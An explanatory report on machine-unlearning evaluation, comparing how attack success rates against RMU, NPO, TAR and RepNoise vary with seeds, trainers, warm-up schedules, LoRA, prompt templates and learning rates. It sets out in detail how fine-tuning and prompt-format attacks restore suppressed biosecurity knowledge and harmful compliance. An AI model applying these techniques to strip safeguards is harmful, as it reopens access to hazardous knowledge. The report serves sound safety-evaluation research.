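# Why attack success rates against machine unlearning differ between papers and reruns

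## What does an attack success rate on an unlearned model measure?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge, data or concepts from a trained model. To test whether the removal worked, researchers attack the unlearned model and see whether the content comes back. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which it does. The term covers several kinds of number, although papers often compare them across methods as if they were the same. Each kind also depends on decisions that have little to do with the unlearning method.

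### What unlearning is for

Privacy was the original motive for unlearning. Language models memorise some of their training text, including personal information, and laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to demand deletion. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) splits the training data into a forget set, whose influence must be removed, and a retain set, on which behaviour should stay the same. The ideal result is the model that would have come from training on the retain set alone. Retraining from scratch gives exactly that model, but it is usually too expensive for a large language model, so most methods adjust the existing weights.

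Hazardous knowledge is harder to specify, because a developer who wants a model to lose its knowledge of dangerous virology, for example, cannot list the training documents that taught it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, therefore work from a sample of relevant papers and aim for an effect that generalises to the whole field. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, had the same problem with image generators, which may have learned nudity or a living artist's style from a large and unknown part of their training images. In both cases, testers normally have no retrained model to use as a reference, so they have to decide in some other way what counts as "removed".

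### The methods under attack

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, raising the model's prediction error instead of lowering it. Its updates do not weaken once the model has forgotten an example, so a long run leaves the model producing gibberish. Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to address this. NPO's updates on an example weaken as the model's probability for that example drops below the original model's, and in their analysis the model then approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than under gradient ascent.

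Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations of a chosen layer of the model towards a scaled random vector on text about the hazardous subject, and keeps them near their original values on harmless text. One version of Li and colleagues' paper presents a closely related method called CUT, which steers towards the difference between a "novice" and an "expert" prompt instead of a random direction.

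*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which starts from a model that already has a safeguard of this sort. Further training simulates 64-step fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the weights so that the attacked copies still do badly on the forbidden subject. RepNoise trains a model's representations of harmful text to look like random noise. Strictly, it defends refusals against harmful fine-tuning, but it faces the same kind of attack. Other researchers have since attacked both TAR and RepNoise again.

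The main image method in this report is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), by Gandikota and colleagues. Stable Diffusion makes a picture by predicting noise and removing it step by step. In ESD, a frozen copy of the model predicts the noise twice, once with the unwanted concept's name in the prompt and once without it. Training then moves the edited model's prediction in the opposite direction from the change caused by adding the name. ESD needs the concept's name but no new images.

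### Three kinds of attack

A relearning attack briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model. The attacker needs the weights, or at least a service that fine-tunes the model on uploaded data. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker without access to the original model or the complete forget set. This attacker has either a skewed part of the forget set or public text on related subjects, and neither contains the answers to the test questions.

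That last condition matters because fine-tuning can also add knowledge. If the attack data contain the answer, a correct reply afterwards is no evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning. Where a model that never saw the forget set exists, running the same attack on it provides a control. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Distance Is Not Enough* with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. After fine-tuning on forget data, the control's score for reproducing the forgotten answers rose from 0.064 to 0.081, while the RMU model's rose from 0.105 to 0.420, so very little of the RMU model's rise looks like new learning.

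Optimised prompts change only the input, not the weights. An attacker who holds the weights can use the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that draws out the answer, as the well-known GCG attack does. Li and colleagues ran GCG against Yi-34B, a 34-billion-parameter chat model, using one biosecurity question and one cybersecurity question. It drew answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the model treated with CUT was still producing gibberish after 2,500. Two questions are too few to give a meaningful success rate, and Li and colleagues call the experiment qualitative. An attacker with only a chat window can still reword the question, wrap it in role-play or refine it over several turns, which are the attacks used in *GUARD* (2026).

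In membership inference, the attacker has a particular text and tries to determine whether the model trained on it, usually from how confident the model is in that text. The attacker needs access to the model's probabilities and, for a sound test, comparable texts that the model certainly never saw. Success means that a trace of the data is still detectable, but unlike the other two attacks, this one doesn't recover anything.

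### A rate over test cases

For N test cases, with question qᵢ and the attacked model's output oᵢ, the definition is

attack success rate = (1/N) × Σ J(qᵢ, oᵢ),

where J is the judge: the person, program or language model that returns 1 if the output counts as a recovery of the removed content and 0 if it does not.

Hu and colleagues report a rate of this form. They used gradient ascent to remove ten of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark from a small language model. For each author, they kept one book title out of the attack data. After the relearning attack, they checked whether the model's answer contained the missing title. The attack succeeded in more than 70% of cases against lightly unlearned models.

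The choice of questions in the denominator matters as much as the choice of judge. A question that the original model could not answer can hardly show recovery, and one that the unlearned model still answers correctly will count as a success even without an attack. Hu and colleagues say they are interested in questions on which the original model scores high and the unlearned model scores low. A paper that keeps every question can report a different rate for the same attack on the same weights.

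### Scores that are not rates

Much of the evidence on attacks is reported in units other than attack success rate. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a set of four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions are closely related to hazardous knowledge but don't contain it. One version of the paper lists 4,157 questions, while the published abstract of *The WMDP Benchmark* lists 3,668. Results are usually reported as accuracy, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still measures forgetting this way. The unlearning method CUT reduced the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr's accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%. Guessing gives 25%, so 29.3% accuracy means that almost no measurable knowledge is left, whereas an attack success rate of 29.3% would mean that the attack recovered the content in nearly a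 third of cases.

Tamirisa and colleagues report two measures in one paper that are not comparable with each other. For hazardous knowledge, they report WMDP accuracy after attack. For refusals, they report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that succeed after fine-tuning. This rate is 63.9% for TAR in their table (61.7% in their text) and 74.5% for RepNoise.

TOFU has a score of its own. The benchmark consists of 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, and the task is to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Since the authors are invented, a researcher can train a second model on the retain set only and have the ideal reference at hand. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a shared code library for unlearning methods and tests, define extraction strength as

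extraction strength = 1 − (shortest prefix of the answer from which the model completes the rest) / (length of the answer).

If a model needs the first 15 tokens of a 20-token answer to finish it correctly, the extraction strength is 1 − 15/20 = 0.25. An average of 0.25 therefore describes how much help the model needs, not the share of answers it recovered. Researchers would also have to choose a cut-off to turn the score into a success rate. Dorna and colleagues compared twelve scores and found extraction strength the most reliable overall, based partly on whether each score could distinguish models trained on the forgotten facts from models that were not. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) tracks extraction strength throughout a relearning attack, alongside that of the retain-only model, which stays low throughout.

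For membership inference, the attack success rate is often the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. The tester sets the threshold so that the attack wrongly flags, say, 1% of texts the model never saw, then measures the share of forget-set texts it flags. Random guessing would score 1% on this measure, and the score changes with the chosen false-positive rate. OpenUnlearning instead reports the area under the ROC curve, which averages over all thresholds and equals 0.5 for random guessing.

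### Normalised recovery

With continuous scores the obvious summary is the rise from before the attack to after it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out the weakness: the rise is hard to interpret when two methods start from different accuracies. A common repair is to divide by the distance that the score could have travelled:

normalised recovery = (after attack − before attack) / (original model − before attack).

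In Tamirisa and colleagues' biosecurity results, for example, the original Llama model scored 70.5% on the WMDP questions. RMU reduced that to 31.2%, and fine-tuning attacks raised it again to an average of 64.9%. Normalised recovery is therefore (64.9 − 31.2) / (70.5 − 31.2), or 86%. For TAR, the scores were 28.1% before the attacks and 35.2% after, which gives 17%. The division also corrects for guessing, because if a model picks at random whenever it does not know the answer, the effect of lucky guesses cancels out.

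An attack success rate does not account for damage to the model's other abilities. TAR was supposed to leave general knowledge intact, but its accuracy on general-knowledge questions was 54.7%, against 67.3% for the original model. If unlearning has ruined a model, an attack may recover nothing.

The fraction is also misleading when the unlearning method removed nothing. On the chemical security questions, the original model scored 47.8%, while one of Tamirisa and colleagues' baselines scored 50.0% after unlearning and 45.7% after attack. The formula gives a recovery of 195%, even though the model had forgotten nothing and the attacks slightly lowered its score.

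Normalised recovery also depends on which score for the original model goes in the denominator. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) reports a TOFU experiment in which the attack trains on half of the forgotten authors and the test uses the other half. The attack raised extraction strength for RMU from 0.029 to 0.195, and the original model scored 0.684, so normalised recovery is 25%. But applying the same attack to the original model cut its score to 0.316, apparently because fine-tuning on some authors damaged what it had learned about the others. With that figure in the denominator, recovery is 58%. Both calculations are defensible, so readers need to know which one a paper uses.

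### From the method to the published number

Between the name of a method and the rate in a table lie eight choices, in roughly this order:

1. The trained model. Before any unlearning, Zephyr-7B scores 65.5% on the WMDP biosecurity questions and Yi-34B scores 76.3%, so there is more to remove from one than from the other.
2. The unlearned checkpoint, meaning the saved version of the unlearned model that the attacker receives. Hu and colleagues found keywords harder to recover the longer unlearning had run.
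3. The attack settings: data, learning rate, schedule, optimiser, number of steps. Tamirisa and colleagues varied all of these across 26 attacks.
4. The seeds, which are the random numbers behind the original training, the unlearning, the attack and the generation of outputs.
5. The attacked checkpoint, the version saved during or after relearning on which the tester scores success. In Hu and colleagues' TOFU experiment the rate fell once relearning went past 40 steps, so the last checkpoint was not the most damaging one.
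6. The test questions. For one experiment Hu and colleagues took 70 WMDP questions and deleted the answer options, which turns recognition into recall.
7. The judge, which may be a keyword search, a human reader or another language model, and which makes mistakes of its own.
8. The aggregation over questions, runs and attacks. The 64.9% for RMU is a mean over 26 attacks, and a real attacker would only need the best of them.

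When a second team gets a different rate, the first question is how many of these choices it kept. A rerun uses the original code and model. If the settings are also the same, little besides the seeds and small differences in hardware and software can explain a gap. A reimplementation is the same attack written in different code, so every default that the first paper left unstated can differ as well. Unlearning methods carry the same risk. Dorna and colleagues found that NPO is formulated differently in the code for TOFU and the code for MUSE, a benchmark built on news articles and books.

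*Distance Is Not Enough* and the Shrink-and-Heal paper both attack RMU on TOFU, using the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, and report extraction strength after fine-tuning on forget data. Chen and colleagues report a rise of 0.315, and the other paper reports 0.166. The first figure is an average over three sizes of forget set, while the second comes from a single size and is measured on TOFU authors that the attacker never trained on. The gap is therefore not evidence that either paper contains an error or that one team's RMU model was more resistant to the attack.

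## Do published results hold when others run the same attack?

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (December 2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google repeated published fine-tuning attacks on two language models, one defended with RepNoise and the other with TAR. The developers of both defences had released their weights and attack code, so the team could start with an almost exact copy of each original experiment. They then changed the setup in stages, varying the order of the training data, the training code, the learning-rate schedule and the format of the test questions. They could reproduce the published numbers, but each was only one result from a wide range. At the top of that range, the defended models scored close to models with no defence.

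### What the developers claimed

Domenic Rosati and colleagues, who developed RepNoise to protect refusals, applied it to Llama-2-7B-Chat, using a training loss with three terms:

loss = L_retain − α × L_forget + β × L_noise

L_retain is the prediction error on ordinary text, which training keeps low. L_forget is the error on answers to harmful questions, and the minus sign means training pushes it up. L_noise measures how far the model's internal representations of harmful text are from random Gaussian noise. The constants α and β weight the last two terms. According to Qi and colleagues' summary of the original results, the model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The developers limited their claim to fine-tuning attacks and warned that a high learning rate could break the defence.

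In the experiments that Qi and colleagues repeated, a small classifier scores each reply's harmfulness from 0 to 1. The result is the average of those scores, not an attack success rate.

Tamirisa and colleagues made a bolder claim for TAR, writing in the first version of their abstract that attackers could not remove the safeguard "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They assumed an attacker with full access to the weights and enough compute for 1,000 to 5,000 steps, and they tested up to 28 attacks. They had settled on many of these attacks early in the project and added others whenever an attack broke an intermediate version of the defence.

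Adding attacks in this way makes the test harder, but it also lets the developers train against them. One attack, which fine-tuned the model on harmless biology and then on the forbidden material, restored accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues included a 64-step version of this attack in TAR's training, the full-length attack reached only 29.7%. Average accuracy across all 26 biosecurity attacks also fell, from 44.9% to 35.2%. TAR's average score thus depends heavily on how closely the test attacks resemble those used in its training.

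### The same code with the data in random order

RepNoise's original attack code had no randomness, so rerunning it would give the same score. It presented the fine-tuning examples in a fixed order, and at test time the model always produced its most likely next token. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples differently for each attack seed and ran every attack five times. They kept the released weights, settings, data and harmfulness classifier.

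Reruns with shuffling off reproduced the published scores, and when shuffling was on, the published scores fell within the range of five runs. Rosati and colleagues had used three learning rates. At the two higher ones, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost the same as Llama-2-7B-Chat without any defence, so an attacker would have needed only a few attempts with the developers' own attack to get a score that high.

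Qi and colleagues first had to fix how the TAR code shuffled its data. The code was set to shuffle the data, but a library that prepares data for training on several processors could put it back in a fixed order or replace the user's seed with its own default. Runs with different seeds could therefore use the examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues fixed this by shuffling the data before passing it to the library.

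They then ran three of the original attacks five times each on TAR-Bio-v2, the corrected version of the model with the biosecurity safeguard. Each run lasted 1,000 steps. In the published results, two of the attacks had failed completely, and the third had raised accuracy on the biosecurity questions to about 45%. These figures again fell within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack reached over 60% accuracy.

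In the same team's tests, TAR-Bio-v2 scored 28.1% before any attack, and the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct model scored 71.1%. An accuracy of 60% is therefore a normalised recovery of (60 − 28.1) / (71.1 − 28.1), or 74%, and the published 45% is a recovery of 39%. For the two attacks that had "failed", recovery rose from almost none to about three quarters.

The published figures can still be correct. A single run can show that an attack can succeed, but it is much weaker evidence that an attack will fail, because the next data order may give a different result. A lack of repeated runs therefore most weakens claims that an unlearned model resists relearning.

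Tamirisa and colleagues found another consequence when they looked into the seed problem. The simulated attacks in TAR's training used the same data-loading library as the test attacks, and in the first release, every data order in the test attacks had already occurred in training. The original evaluation therefore never tested TAR on an unfamiliar order, even where the attack looked new in other respects.

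### A standard trainer in place of the custom one

Qi and colleagues next replaced the original training code with the SFT Trainer from Hugging Face's widely used language-model libraries. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to reproduce example texts. They kept the same weights, data and hyperparameters. Against RepNoise, the attack became stronger and more consistent, and the defended model ended up as harmful as the undefended one.

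One known difference between the two programs is loss masking, which determines which tokens the model is trained to predict. Each fine-tuning example contains a question and an answer, and short examples also contain padding tokens that bring all examples in a batch to the same length. RepNoise's custom code computed the prediction error on all three, so part of each update went into predicting questions and padding. Qi and colleagues computed it only on the answers, which concentrates the attack on the behaviour the attacker wants.

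The two sets of runs also differed in how the model generated its replies. The original code always took the most likely token, while the new code drew tokens at random from the model's probabilities. In their main text, Qi and colleagues describe the trainer as the only difference, but they list the change in generation in their appendix. The size of the gap therefore can't be attributed to the trainer alone. Their comparison between defended and undefended models is more reliable, since both models went through the same pipeline each time.

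Qi and colleagues also found two faults in the original RepNoise data. About 75% of the test questions appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. The developers had selected harmful examples using individual safety labels, although the dataset repeats some questions with conflicting labels, which should be settled by majority vote. Qi and colleagues kept both faults in the main comparison to avoid changing too much at once.

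A separate check used an attack set of 4,986 examples and a test set of 699 questions, with no overlap between the two or with the defence's training data. The models with and without RepNoise still did not differ significantly. Overlapping data was a flaw in the original evaluation, but it does not explain why the attack succeeded in the new one.

With TAR, the standard trainer again tended to produce more stable and more successful attacks. Loss masking does not explain the difference, because Qi and colleagues copied the original setup and computed the loss on every token except padding. They did not isolate the detail that was responsible. This makes it harder to compare two papers, since a reimplementation with the same stated hyperparameters can change the outcome.

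Reimplementing an attack can make it weaker. If an attack fails in newly written code, the failure alone doesn't show whether the defence is strong or the code has a bug. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend testing defences with attack code that many people already use.

### A gentler start, and a smaller set of weights

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. Many training runs begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its full value. One of TAR's original attacks used a 30-step warm-up followed by a constant learning rate. Qi and colleagues extended the warm-up to 100 steps and then lowered the rate along a cosine curve. They changed nothing else, and by their estimate both versions took about 8.8 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations.

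With the original schedule in TAR's own code, results varied widely between runs and the attack sometimes failed. The new schedule consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy, and it worked even better with the standard trainer. The change would require no extra resources from an attacker. This comparison doesn't establish how much such settings matter across a wider range of attacks.

Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, had already reported that an attack using LoRA largely broke the safeguard, and Qi and colleagues obtained the same result. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the model's weights and trains small additional matrices instead. Another of the original attacks had the same hyperparameters but updated all the weights.

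This failure had little effect on the reported average because only two of the 28 biosecurity attacks used LoRA. If 26 attacks left a model at 28% accuracy and two restored it to 70%, the average would be (26 × 28 + 2 × 70) / 28, or 31%, which would look like a successful defence. Twenty of the 28 attacks were variations on fine-tuning with one dataset, so the average mostly reflected TAR's resistance to a single family of attacks.

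Qi and colleagues also used the new schedule to fine-tune on biology texts from the retain set instead of on the forget set. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions largely returned with both the original code and their own. Since the retain set should not contain the forgotten material, they argue that the knowledge must have survived in the weights. They saw a similar effect with RepNoise, where harmful answers largely came back after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

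Harmless fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their biosecurity model on economics texts, which raised its accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%. Its accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. They used a learning rate one tenth as high as the one in the retain-set attack, and their texts came from a subject further from biosecurity. Either difference could explain why the results differ. A developer who had run only the economics test would have overestimated how well the unlearning holds up.

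### Why the same attack can fail once and then succeed

To find out why some attacks on TAR failed, Qi and colleagues plotted the prediction error during fine-tuning. In the two original attacks that often failed, the error rose sharply within the first few steps. The gradients, which determine how the optimiser changes each weight, were extremely large at the same point. They suspect that these gradients caused large, unintended weight changes that damaged the model. A damaged model scores at chance on the biosecurity questions because it can no longer answer questions properly, even if it may still hold the knowledge.

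The longer warm-up tested this idea by keeping the learning rate very low during the unstable opening steps. The sudden rise in error largely disappeared. The error then fell smoothly towards zero, and the model regained most of its accuracy. This is good evidence that the opening steps matter. The exact mechanism is less certain because AdamW, the optimiser in these attacks, rescales gradients before applying them, so a very large gradient does not necessarily cause an equally large change in the weights.

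The developers' own observations are consistent with the attacks damaging the model. Tamirisa and colleagues report that whenever an attack failed to recover the forbidden knowledge, the model's accuracy on other subjects was also low. In preliminary experiments, models with many of the other defences kept their general accuracy after an attack. Tamirisa and colleagues consider the damage acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's responsibility. That is reasonable for a security measure, since an attacker with a broken model has gained nothing. But because of this damage, a low score after an attack on TAR is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, and the attacker can always start again from the released weights.

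Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to avoid a defence that works only at the beginning of an attack. In an earlier design, TAR's training directly increased the attacker's prediction error. The error rose sharply for the first few steps of a simulated attack and then fell, so the attacker recovered quickly. They switched to maximising entropy, which makes the attacked model spread its probability almost evenly over every possible next token. In the simulated attacks, this kept the error high for all 64 steps.

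The effect lasted much longer in one 1,000-step test, where the entropy stayed near its maximum for about 200 steps and the prediction error never dropped below 7. The same attack on a model treated with LLMU, another unlearning method, took fewer than 20 steps to bring the error down to the level at which the forgotten knowledge returns. So TAR slows some attacks considerably, but the curves Qi and colleagues plotted for TAR-Bio-v2 still show the early jump in error that the entropy objective was supposed to prevent.

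Instability early in training also helps explain why the outcome depends on the seed. The order of the data determines which examples the model sees while it is most fragile. It may get through this stage and start to relearn with some orders but not others. This is an inference from Qi and colleagues' error curves and the effect of the warm-up, because they didn't trace individual runs.

After correcting the seed problem, the developers ran the same 1,000-step attack five times with different data orders. The error stayed flat in all five runs for the first 500 steps, so a tester who stopped there would conclude that TAR resists the attack every time. After that the runs began to diverge. By step 1,000 some attacks had succeeded and others had failed, so a tester who ran the attack only once could report either result.

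### A different prompt, and no fine-tuning

The last change did not alter the model's weights. In the standard WMDP test, the model is given each question as plain text, and the tester compares the probabilities it assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token. The most probable letter counts as its answer. By this method, TAR-Bio-v1, the model that Tamirisa and colleagues originally released, scored 24.0%, slightly worse than guessing.

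Qi and colleagues put the same questions into Llama 3's chat template, the format in which the model normally receives a user's messages. The model then tended to reply in sentences that did not begin with an answer letter, so GPT-4o or a human reader extracted the chosen option from the full reply and counted the answer as wrong if there was none. TAR-Bio-v1 scored above 45% with either kind of reader.

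This experiment changes both the prompt and the scoring. Qi and colleagues separated the two in a further test, in which they changed the prompt but still compared the probabilities of the four letters. They varied the chat template and also a special marker that opens a sequence of text. The results, as percentages of biosecurity questions answered correctly, were:

| Prompt format | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TAR-Bio-v1 | TAR-Bio-v2 |
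|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 71.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| With chat template | 56.5 | 30.0 | 25.1 |
| With opening marker | 73.2 | 39.8 | 24.3 |
| With both | 50.2 | 35.4 | 25.1 |

The opening marker alone raised TAR-Bio-v1's score by almost 16 points. The free-text experiment used both the template and the marker, which together give 35.4% when the tester compares letters. Reading the whole reply therefore accounts for roughly ten points of the rise to over 45%. The scoring method also matters for the undefended model, whose score drops from 71.1% to 50.2% with both the template and the marker, although nobody has removed any of its knowledge.

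The released weights of TAR-Bio-v1 must still have contained the knowledge, because no fine-tuning took place that could have added it. The standard test missed it because the suppression worked best in the one format that the test used.

TAR-Bio-v2, which its developers released while the re-evaluation was under way, stayed near chance in every format, including the one with free-text replies. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) announced on 14 October in *tamper-resistance*, TAR's public code repository, that they had found contamination in their instruction-following retain data, and they asked researchers to use v2 for evaluations. The data contained a lot of material that the model was supposed to forget, so training had been preserving some of the knowledge it was meant to suppress.

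The cleaner data made replies less fluent. Qi and colleagues asked the models 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and measured the perplexity of the replies, which is higher when the text is less predictable to another language model (here GPT-2). Average perplexity was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for v1 and 16.4 for v2, which often answered with strings of unrelated words and code. Accuracy on the grade-school arithmetic problems of GSM8K fell from 74.4% in the original model to 1.5% in v1 and 4.8% in v2.

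General-knowledge questions showed much less of this damage. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the original model scored 65.7% and v2 scored 55.0%. That is a substantial loss, but a reader couldn't tell from it that v2 had become almost useless for arithmetic. TAR's biosecurity experiments also used MMLU as their test of general ability. Like WMDP in its standard form, MMLU only requires the model to rank four letters, so a model that can no longer write a coherent sentence can still do fairly well.

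Version 2 therefore resists changes of prompt better, but it is less useful to anyone interested in biology. Its steady scores near 25% don't prove that the knowledge is gone, because several of the fine-tuning attacks in the re-evaluation, all of which were run on this version, restored most of the accuracy.

### How the claim for TAR changed

Tamirisa and colleagues revised their paper in response. They confirmed that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps varies with the order of the data. They retrained their models on clean data and corrected the handling of seeds. They repeated each attack three times with different seeds and reported the averages.

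Tamirisa and colleagues first claimed resistance to "thousands" of steps of fine-tuning, but reduced this to "hundreds of steps" in the abstract of the version published at the ICLR 2025 conference. Their standard attack now lasts 500 steps, about where the five runs of their longer test began to diverge.

The revised claim is easier to defend, and the re-evaluation does not contradict all of it. The runs in which Qi and colleagues exceeded 60% lasted 1,000 steps, beyond the range the developers now emphasise. LoRA remains an exception, and the revised paper describes TAR's robustness to such methods as variable. But the 500-step limit applies only to the test. Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep training, so the narrower claim is useful mainly as an estimate of how much extra effort TAR demands of an attacker.

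The revision also changed the scores of methods that nobody had retrained to fix a problem. Two simple baselines, Max Entropy and Min Posterior, have the same accuracy before the attacks in both versions of the results table (33.2% and 50.4%). Their average accuracy after the attacks rose between the earlier and later versions, from 60.1% to 65.8% for Max Entropy and from 57.2% to 66.0% for Min Posterior. The later averages cover 26 attacks with repeated seeds, while the earlier version describes up to 28 attacks. Changing the set of attacks and the number of repeats apparently moved an average by almost nine points, even within one research group and one paper.

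A later study that cites TAR's resistance to "thousands of steps" and one that cites "hundreds" may both be quoting the paper correctly. Similarly, a study that attacks TAR-Bio-v1 and one that attacks v2 may both be correct in saying they attacked TAR. If studies don't specify the version of the paper and the exact checkpoint, a difference between their results may have nothing to do with their attacks.

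### Evidence beyond the original re-evaluation

Sarah Zhang's MIT thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), gives some independent support for the finding about randomness. Zhang attacked TAR both by updating all its weights and with parameter-efficient methods, the family that includes LoRA. She found that TAR was more resistant than models without a safeguard, but that the same attack succeeded from some initialisations and failed from others. She considers this a critical security risk because an attacker needs only one success.

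Zhang's result agrees with the re-evaluation that TAR makes some attacks harder but that its resistance is unreliable. In LoRA, part of the randomness comes from the matrices it adds, which normally start from random values. An attack that updates all the weights of a released model starts from the same weights every time, so the variation has to come from elsewhere, such as the order of the data.

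Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves tested RepNoise as a rival method. The attack success rate against RepNoise was 74.5%, slightly above the 72.5% against a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model with no special defence. The comparison is loose, because they applied RepNoise to the older Llama-2-7B. Their attacks and test questions also differed from those in the original RepNoise experiments, so this was not a rerun. Even so, they found little sign of the protection that RepNoise's developers had reported.

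They also attacked RMU on all three WMDP subjects. In chemical security, the attacks raised its average accuracy from 27.5% to 46.0%, compared with 47.8% for the original model, a normalised recovery of 91%. In cybersecurity, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 42.2%, compared with 46.4% for the original, a recovery of 75%. Because these are averages over 24 attacks and the results are consistent across subjects, a single favourable random seed is unlikely to explain them. RMU has no component designed to resist fine-tuning, so its weakness here is less surprising than TAR's.

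Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only two defences, RepNoise and TAR. They chose these because the developers had clearly defined the attacker and what would count as a failure, which made a fair rerun possible. This was a good reason to choose them, but it doesn't make them a representative sample. Other papers may have vaguer claims and unreleased code, and their results could be more or less fragile. Two cases are too few to estimate what share of published attack results would hold up in a rerun.

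TAR and RepNoise both push the model's representations of harmful text towards random noise, and both were applied to models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that are now well behind the frontier. The early instability that makes attacks on TAR unpredictable may be a side effect of training against simulated attacks. Attack results for an unlearning method without such training might vary much less when the seed changes. A RepNoise model that starts complying with harmful requests again has not necessarily regained any lost knowledge.

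The direction of the differences also needs careful interpretation, because almost every change that Qi and colleagues made helped the attacker. This was partly because they treated unlearning as a security problem, where the worst case matters, and therefore emphasised the most successful of five runs. They also designed the longer warm-up to overcome TAR's early instability. A team that repeated the original attacks and reported only the average would have found a smaller gap, and might have announced a successful replication from the same data.

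There is some reason to expect similar results elsewhere. Qi and colleagues mention a concurrent study by Jakub Łucki and others, who found that other unlearning methods also leave recoverable knowledge behind. They also point to research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Over roughly a decade, researchers in that field have broken defences that others published in leading venues, either by adapting the attack slightly or by correcting details of its implementation. The people who build a defence usually also write the first attack on it, and they have little incentive to keep improving that attack once it fails.

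## How much does the result depend on the attacker's settings?

Changing an attack's settings can make it much stronger. In Qi and colleagues' tests on TAR, a longer warm-up was enough to make an unreliable attack succeed consistently. Chen and colleagues tested this more systematically by attacking the same unlearned models repeatedly, changing one setting at a time. For a single RMU model, extraction strength after the attack ranged from 0.035, the same as before the attack, to 0.999, at which the model completed almost every forgotten answer without help.

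### Five learning rates

The experiments use the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and the TOFU task of forgetting 10% of the authors (400 question-and-answer pairs). The attacker fine-tunes on the forget set and the retain set together for one epoch (one pass through the data) with the AdamW optimiser. Chen and colleagues attacked models treated with RMU, NPO and their own method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP). FRP identifies weights that matter more on the forget set than on the retain set, and sets 3% of the weights in the feed-forward layers to zero. The control is again a model trained only on the retain set.

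Each cell below gives extraction strength first and then utility, a combined score from nine measurements of what the model should still know.

| Learning rate | RMU | NPO | FRP | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 0.035 / 0.581 | 0.085 / 0.568 | 0.062 / 0.405 | 0.060 / 0.593 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.047 / 0.584 | 0.104 / 0.565 | 0.095 / 0.467 | 0.062 / 0.590 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.461 / 0.587 | 0.137 / 0.576 | 0.120 / 0.484 | 0.068 / 0.588 |
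| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.611 / 0.592 | 0.259 / 0.590 | 0.178 / 0.499 | 0.103 / 0.582 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.358 / 0.550 | 0.270 / 0.550 | 0.207 / 0.474 | 0.135 / 0.541 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.134 / 0.445 | 0.134 / 0.442 | 0.129 / 0.337 | 0.109 / 0.446 |

For RMU, extraction strength rises steeply with the learning rate and then falls. At 5 × 10⁻⁶ it is only 0.047, because the weights move too little for the model to recover much of the unlearned material. It rises to 0.461 at 10⁻⁵ and reaches its highest value, 0.611, at 2 × 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁴ it is down to 0.134, so a tester who had tried only that rate would have reported a fairly resistant model.

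The RMU model keeps all its utility up to 2 × 10⁻⁵, so the attacker gets the knowledge back in a working model. At 10⁻⁴ the model has lost almost a quarter of its utility, and this damage probably explains its low score, as it does in some of the failed attacks on TAR. A damaged model can rarely reproduce an answer token for token. The control model has nothing to recover, so its rise to 0.135 is ordinary learning from the attack data. It also learns less at 10⁻⁴.

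A drop in utility is therefore a useful warning that an attack was too aggressive, but there is no such warning when an attack is too weak. In the 5 × 10⁻⁶ row, utility is intact and extraction strength is low, as they would be if unlearning had succeeded. Only another run at a higher rate can show that the attack was too weak.

The best learning rate also differs between methods. RMU's score peaks at 2 × 10⁻⁵, and NPO's and FRP's peak at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Chen and colleagues' main experiments use 10⁻⁵ for every model. At that rate, RMU's score rises 74% as much as it does at its best rate, FRP's 40% and NPO's 28%. Using 10⁻⁵ throughout therefore understates how much an attack can raise all three scores, especially NPO's. These figures come from one seed, and NPO's scores at its two best rates are too close to place its peak exactly.

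### The same learning rate with another optimiser

A learning rate means little without the name of the optimiser, because optimisers turn it into a change of weights in different ways. For a weight with gradient g and learning rate η, the main rules are roughly:

- SGD: change = −η × g
- AdamW: change = −η × (running average of g) / √(running average of g²)
- Adagrad: change = −η × g / √(sum of all g² so far)

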